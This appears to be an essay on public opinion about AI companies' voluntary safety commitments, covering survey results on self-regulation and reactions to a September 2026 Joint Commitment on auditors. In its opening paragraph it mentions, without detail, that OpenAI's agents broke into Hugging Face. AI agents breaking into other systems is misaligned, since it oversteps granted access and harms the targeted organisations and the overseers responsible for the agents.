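Three-quarters of Americans think AI companies haven't done enough to prevent major damage, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International). The poll appeared on 22 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and a researcher had left Anthropic with a public warning. Three years of voluntary commitments had not convinced most people that companies were doing enough, though the figure might have been higher without them. The poll also came a week before the Joint Commitment, so it couldn't measure reactions to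 it.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked more directly about self-regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

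People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They chose government over company authority only about 3 points more often. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries showed no clear preference between government and company authority.

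So people may object less to companies writing their own rules than to rules that don't put safety first, which would leave some room for voluntary commitments if the public believed in them. But the survey described who would have authority, not whether a particular company had kept its word. It also predates the break-ins of 2026, which could have made people less willing to leave safety to companies.

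There is little evidence that successful pledges reduce demand for regulation by increasing trust in AI companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that, in most of its statistical models, people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of regulation. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant relationship between trust in technology companies and support for regulating AI, and Coca-Cola's promises improved its image without reducing support for a law.

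### How the Joint Commitment went down

Many of the legislators, advocates and analysts who read the Joint Commitment of September 2026 disagreed about it in predictable ways. According to The News International, safety advocates pointed out that Trump's phrase "morally binding" doesn't mean enforceable. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said existing security laws would punish companies that neglected the risks. The advocates replied that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy research group, thought the meeting let the government show it was listening to people's concerns while maintaining that regulation holds back innovation.

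Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, welcomed the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders. His response resembles what Kim and colleagues found with Walmart. Companies that have agreed to admit auditors can less easily argue that a law requiring auditors would be unworkable. State and federal drafts already included internal controls and outside audits, and California had passed the first law on audit standards that same month.

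The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, hoped for something closer to the effect that Malhotra and colleagues described. It suggested that a public commitment, backed by possible FTC action, could calm some of the concerns behind calls for further regulation. But it also worried that new developers could ignore commitments they had never signed, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that might one day apply to them.

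Khanna and Cato both saw the outside auditor as an improvement. Khanna thought it would be more useful if it answered to the government, while Cato liked that companies could choose an auditor without a government licence. Each found a reason in the same page to keep pursuing the policy they already preferred.
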